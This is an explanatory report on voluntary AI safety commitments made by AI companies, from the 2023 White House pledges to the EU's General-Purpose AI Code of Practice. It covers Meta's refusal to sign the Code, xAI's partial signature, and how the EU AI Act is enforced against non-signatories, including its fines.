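# AI companies that refuse safety commitments, and laws that make common practice mandatory

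## What had AI companies promised before the laws came?

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly publish two kinds of safety document. A safety framework describes how the company tests for severe risks, which safeguards it applies and when. A transparency report, which companies often call a system card or model card, is published when a model is released and describes what it can do, where it fails and what the tests found. Developers took up both practices before any law required them, partly under promises to governments. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has bound providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products. California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, took effect in January 2026.

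If most large developers already publish these documents, it is not obvious why it matters that a few do not, or what a law can add. One possible answer is that a single company can create a severe risk, since its model could help somebody make a pathogen even if five competitors tested theirs. Another is that companies can drop a voluntary practice whenever they choose. The strength of both answers depends on how firm the existing practice was and how many companies shared it. Companies made three main sets of promises between 2023 and 2025, which differ more than the shared label "voluntary" suggests.

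### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to a list of voluntary commitments, public promises with no legal penalty of their own. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the fact sheet preserved as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

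The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the companies' eight commitments in full. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), with outside experts taking part. They would share information about risks with each other and with governments, guard unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish a report on each significant new model, and prioritise research on societal risks such as bias. Finally, they would build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

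Some of these promises are much easier to break than others. Anyone can check whether a report on a new model exists, and the companies agreed on what it should contain, including safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. But a large AI company could hardly fail to support research on society's greatest challenges. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* pointed out that many of the promises covered work the companies would probably have done anyway. To that extent, the list is better evidence of what was already common practice than of what the White House changed.

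The scope was also narrower than the announcement suggested. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Read literally, the text would let a company that trailed the leaders keep releasing models without having to report on any of them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed the scope when eight more companies joined in September 2023, to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. The new signatories were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

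The administration appointed no one to check whether companies kept these commitments. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, and Wang and colleagues found two years later that there was still no monitoring mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might conceivably have acted against a company that broke its word, but the commitments themselves set up no process for that.

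The White House called these commitments, the first large voluntary pledge in the field, "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies signed a text saying that they meant to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea secured the next set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They included companies from China, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, France and Canada as well as the United States. Four more companies joined later.

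The text the companies signed at Seoul, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, includes a list of "current best practices" that repeats the eight White House commitments in the same order and nearly the same words. So xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took on much the same list by signing at Seoul, though it never publicly appeared among the White House signatories.

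At Seoul, each company made a new promise, to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate countermeasures, and explain how the company planned to stay below them and what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The White House list had covered activities such as testing and reporting, but not what a company should do after a bad test result.

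*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, quotes the main steps of Meta's framework. Meta first lists outcomes it regards as catastrophic, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. It then describes concrete scenarios that could lead there, such as a small group of these people being able to carry out complex laboratory protocols reliably. A model's risk level depends on how far it would *uniquely* enable such a scenario, so help that people could get elsewhere counts for less. If a model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot reduce the risk, its stated policy is to stop development.

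A transparency report records what happened when a company tested one model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons. It also tested how well the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and measured its accuracy on LAB-Bench, an open set of biology questions. The framework defines which results would be alarming, so a reader needs both documents to tell how close the model came.

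The weak point of the Seoul commitments is that each company sets its own risk thresholds and then judges whether it has crossed them. The signatories agreed to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but no outsider has to approve a threshold. They may also withhold information from the public if they judge that disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The resulting frameworks vary a good deal. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, nine contained capability thresholds and eight contained conditions for halting development. Cohere's concentrated on things like malware and discriminatory outputs rather than the severe risks that the Seoul text was about.

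People close to the process expected law to follow here too. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promises but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, thought they helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". Both statements appear in the UK government's press release announcing the deal, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

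### The EU Code of 2025

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (from here on, the Code), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, looks at first like one more voluntary document. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, and no company has to sign. It has three chapters:

- **Transparency.** For each model a signatory fills in a standard form on matters such as architecture, training data, energy use and permitted uses. It keeps the form for at least ten years and hands it over when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, asks for it.
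- **Copyright.** A signatory adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Its web crawlers respect machine-readable signals from sites that do not want their content used for training, and rights holders get a contact point for complaints.
- **Safety and security.** This chapter matters only to the few providers whose models carry "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. They write a safety and security framework, send the AI Office a report on each such model before release, and report serious incidents.

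The third chapter of the Code of Practice adopts the Seoul idea of a framework with risk levels fixed in advance, but for a different audience. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office receives the complete, unredacted framework, while the public receives a summary where that is necessary to reduce risks. The transparency chapter likewise encourages companies to publish their documentation but doesn't require it. A company can therefore follow the Code and still show the public less than a competitor that voluntarily publishes everything.

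The Code differs from the White House and Seoul commitments mainly in its relation to the law. Those commitments were not tied to any law, so a company that did not sign had no obligations under them. The Code rests on duties that the AI Act imposes whether a company signs or not. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, with some relief for open-source models. The European Commission's *Article 53*, its online edition of the relevant part of the Act, lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance and requires those who do not to show "alternative adequate means" of complying.

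When Meta turned down the Code in July 2025, its duties under the AI Act did not change, but it gave up a convenient way of showing that it met them. Had it turned down the Seoul commitments, it would have been declining to promise a safety framework. Its refusal of the Code is therefore weaker evidence about what it does on safety than a refusal at Seoul would have been, though one can still read it as a sign of the company's attitude to regulation, as many people did.

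The European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and some much smaller European firms. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

AI companies continued to make voluntary pledges after the laws came. At the end of September 2026, AI executives signed an accord to "self-police" after a meeting at the White House (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). The accord is "morally binding", like the promises of 2023.

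### Four ways to lag

Advocates of regulation often call companies "laggards" if they do or disclose less on safety than most comparable developers. The term covers at least four different kinds of conduct, and anyone using it needs to state the standard they are applying, because no large developer has refused every commitment. Meta and xAI, which critics name most often, both signed the safety commitments at the Seoul summit and have both published a safety framework. Meta was also among the first seven companies to make voluntary commitments at the White House, and it has since joined a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, according to *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*, published by the Croatian outlet Bug.

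A company can **refuse to sign**, as Meta did with the Code. This kind of refusal is the most visible, since no one has to investigate to discover it and the company usually gives its reasons. Perhaps for that reason, it also gets the most attention.

A company can sign only part of the EU's code of practice. xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It therefore has to satisfy the Commission on transparency and copyright in some other way. The chapter it accepted covers severe risks, so it would be odd to call xAI a laggard on safety because of this choice.

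A company can sign a commitment without fulfilling it. Six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories were missing from METR's list of published frameworks in December 2025, some ten months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The Seoul terms cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory without such a model could argue that it didn't need to publish a framework. Still, IBM, Mistral AI and Inflection AI had also signed at least one of the other two instruments, so a count of signatures would rank them ahead of companies that did publish. Such failures can be found only by checking the documents company by company.

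A company can also **deliver and later retreat**. Wang and colleagues list ways that voluntary measures go wrong, including companies that stay out, do nothing after joining, implement only a part, or act in ways nobody can verify. They leave out companies that keep a promise for a while and then weaken it. Doing so need not be a breach. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly, and a signatory of the Code may withdraw at any time. The White House commitments had no procedure for leaving. After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would stick to those commitments. Inflection AI and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Several others sent general statements about responsible AI, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. None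 of these responses amounts to a retreat, but an outsider could not have told from them which of the sixteen still considered themselves bound.

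## Which companies refused to sign, and what reasons did they give?

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, eight days after the Commission published the text and two weeks before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to take effect. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that Kaplan objected to the Code because it "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

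Kaplan predicted that the over-reach would "throttle" the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that want to build on them. According to TipRanks, a financial news site, he also said that others shared Meta's concerns, citing a letter from earlier that month in which 44 large European businesses, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". In the passages the press quoted, Kaplan didn't name any measure he objected to or explain where the uncertainty lay, so anyone testing his complaints has to infer what he meant.

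Meta had opposed rules of this kind for years. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, records that Meta lobbied EU institutions in 2022 and 2023 against strict obligations for general-purpose models and in favour of exemptions for open-source systems. In 2024 it lobbied against SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding Californian safety bill. In 2025 it opposed New York's RAISE Act through industry groups such as Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance, and argued that federal rules should override state laws on AI. It took no public position on SB 53.

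The final AI Act contains a limited exemption for open-source models. Under Article 53, in the European Commission's edition, providers of these models don't have to draw up the technical documentation that other providers must prepare for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Their other duties remain, and the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. It therefore offered Meta the least for its most capable open models.

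This history makes the refusal unsurprising, but it doesn't explain why Meta refused when others signed. The Future of Life Institute records a similar history for OpenAI and Google DeepMind in those years. OpenAI lobbied EU officials in 2023 to spare models like GPT-4 from strict duties, and Google DeepMind argued that the law should regulate particular applications rather than the underlying models. Both companies also opposed SB 1047, yet OpenAI and Google signed the full Code.

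### Does the Code go beyond the AI Act?

Kaplan's complaint about scope is the easier of the two to check, because anyone can compare the Code with the Act. The Act's main duties for these companies are in Article 53, which covers all providers of general-purpose models, and *Article 55*, which adds duties for models with systemic risk. The table compares these duties with four promises in the Code. The safety promises come from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of that part of the Code.

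| Subject | What the Act requires | What a signatory promises |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (Article 55) | Do so, and bring in independent outside evaluators unless an exemption applies |
| Serious incidents | Report them "without undue delay" (Article 55) | Send a first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights |
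| Future plans | No duty in either article | Describe to the AI Office, in outline, how the company means to develop the model over the next six months |
| Copyright | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting rights holders' opt-outs (Article 53) | Have the policy, and also keep crawlers off known piracy sites, build safeguards against infringing output and handle complaints |

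Kaplan's complaint applies best to outside testing. When the first draft proposed it in late 2024, The Decoder, a news site on AI, observed that the Act did not provide for external audits and could cite only a passage in the Act's preamble as support. The drafters kept the idea but allowed two exemptions. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company may do without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process, or if it cannot find anyone qualified. Otherwise it must give access to evaluators who have no financial, operational or management dependence on it.

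A defender of the Code can reply that Article 55 requires testing that reflects the state of the art, and that the state of the art now includes independent testing. The duty in the same article to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks is broad enough to support this too. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the article does not explicitly require outside evaluators, and legislators could have added that requirement if they wanted it.

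The six-month outlook is a clearer addition, since neither article contains anything like it. The Act's confidentiality rules cover what a company sends to the AI Office, so competitors should not see it. Still, a company might understandably prefer not to give a regulator research plans that the Act does not require.

The statute requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the code turns this into fixed numbers of days. A company that had only the statute's words to go on would have good grounds to complain of legal uncertainty. Kaplan's complaints about legal uncertainty and about going beyond the statute therefore conflict here, because a code that spells out a vague duty in detail will almost inevitably contain things that are not in the statute.

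His case is weaker on copyright, even though companies complained about it a great deal. Article 53 requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law as a whole, and "in particular" with opt-outs, so it can reasonably cover safeguards against a model reproducing a protected song or article. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, called the third draft "unnecessarily restrictive on copyright", but it thought the measures against pirated training data and infringing output made sense. It objected to the rule that developers must respect machine-readable opt-outs. Article 53 expressly includes opt-outs, so Bruegel was objecting at least partly to the law itself.

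The drafters had also made concessions by then. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that the third draft only encouraged companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy, while an earlier version had required them to. The third draft still had a measure on protected material that a company obtains from others instead of crawling the web itself, but the final chapter has no such measure.

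So "far beyond the scope" is an overstatement, though the safety chapter does contain requirements that the Act doesn't. The strongest objection to the complaint is that these extra requirements bind only companies that sign. A provider that finds outside evaluators unacceptable can decline to sign and show the Commission another adequate way of complying with Article 55.

### Was the Code legally uncertain?

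The complaint has more basis than Kaplan gave in his one sentence. The law firm Paul, Weiss advised clients that the drafters had cut detail on risk frameworks from the final text and relied more on general principles, which left "a lack of clarity" about what a framework should contain. Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the chapter's glossary defines as going beyond best practice. That standard changes as research advances, so a company can't know today what it will require in two years.

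The copyright chapter's opening recitals also state that following the Code does not amount to complying with EU copyright law, which remains a matter for the courts. A company could therefore follow the whole chapter and still lose a lawsuit over its training data.

Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, title page). They and their vice-chairs had their own concerns about clarity. They issued a statement on the day the Code came out, so it is not a reply to Kaplan, but it addresses similar issues. They described the chapter as one way to comply with the Act, and said they had reached it after several rounds of comments from companies and others, through "difficult trade-offs" and under "challenging legal constraints".

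The drafters had written the code assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the duties for systemic risk. The Act, however, presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that mark within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, to give companies a quick way to contest it, or to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks at the frontier. The drafters themselves thought it unclear whom the rules would cover, but this uncertainty came from the Act, so Meta could not avoid it by declining to sign.

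The Commission's position is close to the opposite of Kaplan's. On its official page about the Code, it promises signatories more legal certainty than companies that prove their compliance in other ways. It published further guidance on the general-purpose rules on the day of Kaplan's post, and on 1 August it formally confirmed the Code as a compliance tool, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Both sides may be right, because a signatory knows better how the regulator will approach it but may still not know exactly what it has promised.

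### Companies that objected and signed anyway

Meta's complaints were common in the industry. What set it apart was the conclusion that it drew from them.

xAI came nearest to sharing that conclusion. In the post in which it accepted the safety and security chapter, the company wrote that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were clearly an "over-reach", according to Reuters. That is almost Kaplan's word, yet xAI applied it to a different part of the text. The chapter it signed is the one with the outside evaluators and the six-month outlook, where the Code goes furthest past the wording of the Act.

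xAI declined to sign the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, which covers documentation that Article 53 of the AI Act already requires from every provider outside the open-source exemption. By not signing, xAI avoided a particular documentation form but still has the underlying duty. Its disagreement on this point may well be with the Act itself, which its statement criticised along with the Code.

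Google signed the whole Code, despite its concerns. On 30 July 2025 Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but that he remained concerned that the Act and the Code could slow AI down in Europe. His main concerns were departures from EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets (Euronews, 2025). All three could have been reasons to refuse, but Walker said Google was signing in the hope that the Code would give Europeans access to "secure, first-rate AI tools as they become available" (Tech.eu, *Google to sign EU's AI code of practice*, 2025). At that point Meta was the only American technology giant that had said it would not sign.

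Unlike Kaplan, the 44 European companies in the letter he cited were asking the Commission for a delay. The five he named supply car parts, industrial equipment, aircraft, business software and banking, and the Code would probably affect them mainly as customers of the companies it addresses. Mistral AI, the French developer, is a better comparison with Meta because it builds general-purpose models itself. It was among several European AI firms that had asked for a two-year delay of the Act, which the Commission declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Mistral AI then signed the whole Code, so wanting a delay evidently didn't prevent a company from accepting it.

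### Who is missing from the list

As of September 2026 the European Commission's list had 21 full signatories:

- **From North America:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER.
- **From Europe and elsewhere:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias.

xAI's single chapter appears in a separate note. Meta had not joined in the fourteen months since its refusal, and xAI had not added the other two chapters.

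Only seven of the sixteen companies that made the White House commitments in 2023 and 2024 have signed the Code. The other nine are Meta, Apple, Nvidia, Salesforce, Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI and Inflection AI. Of the sixteen original signatories at Seoul, eight have signed the Code in full and xAI has signed part of it. Some of the companies that haven't signed may not offer a general-purpose model in the EU and would have no reason to sign. Others may have decided against it without saying so. Meta stands out because it is large, builds models that compete with the leaders', and announced its refusal.

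The big Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Zhipu.ai, are not on the list either, although Zhipu.ai did sign at Seoul. None of them is known to have issued a refusal like Kaplan's, so we can't assume they share his reasons. Some of them do help make rules in China. The Future of Life Institute notes that DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary Chinese standard on the security of generative AI services, which covers training data and model safety but not frontier risks. Alibaba helped draft a binding standard on labelling AI-generated content. Their work on these standards is little evidence of what they think of the EU's rules.

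### The same companies in 2026

A year later Meta signed a different EU code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which the European Commission published in June 2026. Like the general-purpose Code, it is a voluntary aid to meeting binding duties, as the Commission's press release, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), explains. Those duties began on 2 August 2026, when the Act started requiring clear labels on deepfakes, among other things.

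Google announced on 24 July that it was signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency (Massin, 2026). Meta followed on 28 July, five days before the duties became binding, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The European Commission (2026) lists both companies in the section for providers, along with Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI is not on that list.

Meta's tone had softened somewhat. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Markus Reinisch (2026), its vice-president of public policy for Europe, wrote that signing reflected a principle the company had followed since February 2024, when it set out how it would label AI-generated content on its platforms. He still warned against a growing array of labels that would overwhelm people and against "additional regulatory complexity for providers", but promised to work with the AI Office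 on both.

This signature rules out the simplest explanation of Meta's 2025 refusal, that it won't sign any European code tied to the AI Act. It is weaker evidence that Meta has changed its mind, because the labelling code matched what Meta was already doing, according to Reinisch, and it involves no outside evaluators or copyright policy.

In September 2026 the leading companies made further promises, this time in the United States. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Musk's post did not commit xAI to anything. Mark Zuckerberg responded to the essay's wider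 call to slow down by implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Seventeen days after the essay, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted the accord, which has no legal force, with the fines the same companies face in the EU.

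Meta and xAI thus agreed in Washington to some outside scrutiny. Kaplan could have had similar scrutiny in mind when he complained of over-reach in Brussels. The two promises are not equivalent, because an auditor checks a company's internal controls while an evaluator tests its models. Even so, Meta probably did not object to outside scrutiny as such. It may have cared more about who would enforce the promise.

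### What might explain Meta's refusal

Meta's only documented reasons are those Kaplan gave, and its lobbying record shows that he was expressing a settled view. Any other reasons attributed to Meta are inferences, some better than others.

Meta has released many of its models for anyone to download. A company that does this can't recall a model or watch how people use it, which makes some of the Code's promises awkward, such as monitoring a model after release and tracking serious incidents. Meta is on record lobbying for open-source exemptions, but any link to its refusal of the Code is a guess. Mistral AI also releases open models, and it signed all three chapters. The Code makes some allowance for such companies by requiring providers of open-source models only to warn users against infringing copyright, while other providers must forbid it in their terms of use.

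xAI and Google named copyright as a concern, but Meta's Kaplan did not. Signing the full code would have meant promising in writing to stay off piracy sites and not to get around paywalls, and a company with doubts about its past or future training data might hesitate to do that. If copyright had been the main obstacle, however, Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did thirteen days after Meta refused. Meta may not have known in July that the Commission would accept a partial signature, but it more likely had objections beyond copyright.

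Meta may have refused to sign as a way of bargaining with Brussels, though there is no documentary evidence of such a plan. Kaplan aimed much of his post at European AI policy in general, and he invoked a letter that asked for a pause in the law. He had a powerful ally in the American administration, which accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign when the Code was confirmed two weeks later, as Bertuzzi reported. A public refusal by a company of Meta's size would have added to that pressure whether or not Meta intended it. But staying out also meant giving up some influence over how the Code is applied. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to work out how to apply it consistently, and Meta has no seat there as a signatory.

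Meta could refuse to sign without much immediate risk. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, as the Future of Life Institute explains in its overview of the Code. Until then it could not demand information or access to a model, or order a recall. Google and OpenAI had the same grace period and signed, so the delay at most explains why Meta felt able to refuse, not why it wanted to. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and a month later Meta was still not on the list of signatories.

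## What happens in the EU to a company that does not sign?

A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the AI Act as a signatory, and it faces the same maximum fine if it breaks them. But it must show the AI Office in some other way that it complies, and it can expect more questions.

### Proving compliance with and without the Code

Companies must meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55 whether or not they sign. For example, a provider must publish the summary of training content on its website and wherever it distributes the model, no later than when the model enters the EU market, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 53 requires every provider to cooperate with the Commission.

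A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission explains in its answers to companies that it will focus on whether a signatory follows the Code, so the two sides don't have to argue about whether measures the company devised itself satisfy the Act. The Commission also promised that if a company had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it catch up.

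This is useful, but it does not give a company immunity. Under Article 53 of the AI Act (European Commission edition), a company that follows a harmonised European standard gets a "presumption of conformity" for whatever the standard covers, so the authorities start by assuming that it complies. A code of practice gives no such presumption. Companies may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but only until a harmonised standard exists. If the EU eventually adopts one, Meta could follow it and have stronger legal protection than the Code offers, without signing the Code.

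Until then, a non-signatory has to show "alternative adequate means" of complying. It must report its measures to the AI Office, which expects an explanation of how they meet the Act's requirements. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code. A company that did this would still have to go through the Code measure by measure and justify each departure. The gap analysis is only an example, so the company could instead argue directly from the text of the Act, but it would have to persuade an office that has already approved the Code as adequate.

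The Commission also warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The requests could continue throughout a model's life and cover later modifications. This is probably more a nuisance than a deterrent for a company with Meta's legal department, but it might burden a small developer more.

These consequences apply chapter by chapter, so xAI faces them only on transparency and copyright.

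### When the duties began

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Sorena's *GPAI and foundation model obligations*. PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025) gives the same deadline for those models' training summaries. The extra time depends on when the model was released, not on whether its provider signed. A company that released one model in the spring of 2025 and another a year later could lawfully still be preparing the paperwork for the first when all of it was already due for the second.

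### From a question to a fine

The Commission has four main instruments against a provider, in rising order of severity:

1. **Request for information.** Under Article 91 the Commission can require documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request is binding. It must give its legal basis and a deadline, and warn of fines for incomplete or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.
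2. **Evaluation.** If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.
3. **Corrective measures.** The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).
4. **Proceedings and a fine.** The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings, allows at least 21 days for a written reply, and may then impose a fine.

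Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, evaluators can get access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it. This access can exceed what the company gives its own staff. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logs that would let the company trace what the evaluators did. The company can object to a particular expert if it doubts their independence, and its outside lawyers can see the case file once the company receives the preliminary findings.

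The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. It can use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, and it can provisionally keep a model off the market first if it sees an urgent risk of serious harm. It has five years to impose a fine, and if the breach is continuing, that period starts when the breach ends. So if a company failed to publish a training summary, the five years would not start while the summary was still missing.

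Businesses that build a general-purpose model into their own products can also lodge a complaint against the model's provider. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry.

For now, a threat by the Commission to examine every non-signatory's models in depth would not be very credible. Before the enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In July 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced a call to strengthen the EU's capacity to evaluate models, with the aim of having it in operation by 2027, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*.

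### What the maximum fine would be for Meta

The Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds, which include breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly, and failing to carry out a measure the Commission requested. Refusing to sign the Code is not one of them.

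The €15 million is the maximum fine for companies with a turnover below €500 million, not a minimum. Above that turnover, 3% of turnover is more than €15 million and becomes the maximum instead. Some press reports, such as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, mention fines of up to 7% of turnover, but that figure describes the Act as a whole. The percentage limit for providers of general-purpose models is 3%.

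Meta reported revenue of roughly $200 billion for 2025. Three per cent of that is about $6 billion, more than 300 times the fixed sum of €15 million, so the fixed sum would not apply to Meta. If the Commission decided on a fine in 2027, it would use Meta's 2026 turnover.

The fine could reach six billion dollars in the worst imaginable case, but refusing to sign does not automatically lead to a fine of that size. The Commission has to set the amount according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so a late training summary should bring a far smaller fine than years of releasing dangerous models without testing them. The Commission's record under other laws also suggests that fines will fall well below the maximum. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment, although that law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide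 turnover, which for Google would be tens of billions.

A company calculating its expected cost would also multiply the fine by the chance of being caught. If Meta saw a 5% chance of a fine at one tenth of the maximum (both numbers are invented), its expected cost would be 0.05 × 0.1 × $6 billion, or $30 million, which Meta earns in under an hour and a half. The cost of not signing is only what refusal adds to this expected cost of breaking the Act, perhaps because the AI Office looks harder at the company or gives it less credit for good faith. A signature might count in a company's favour when the Commission sets a fine, but no public case yet shows how much.

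Losing access to the European market would harm a provider more than most fines would. The Commission would presumably block access only for a model it thought dangerous, whether or not the provider had signed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission sent its first binding requests in late August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power. Mondaq describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

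The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said it had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them in recent months, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). So on both subjects, companies that were already talking to the AI Office stood a better chance of avoiding a formal letter. A company that refused to sign but stayed in contact with the Office might have received less attention than one that signed and stopped communicating.

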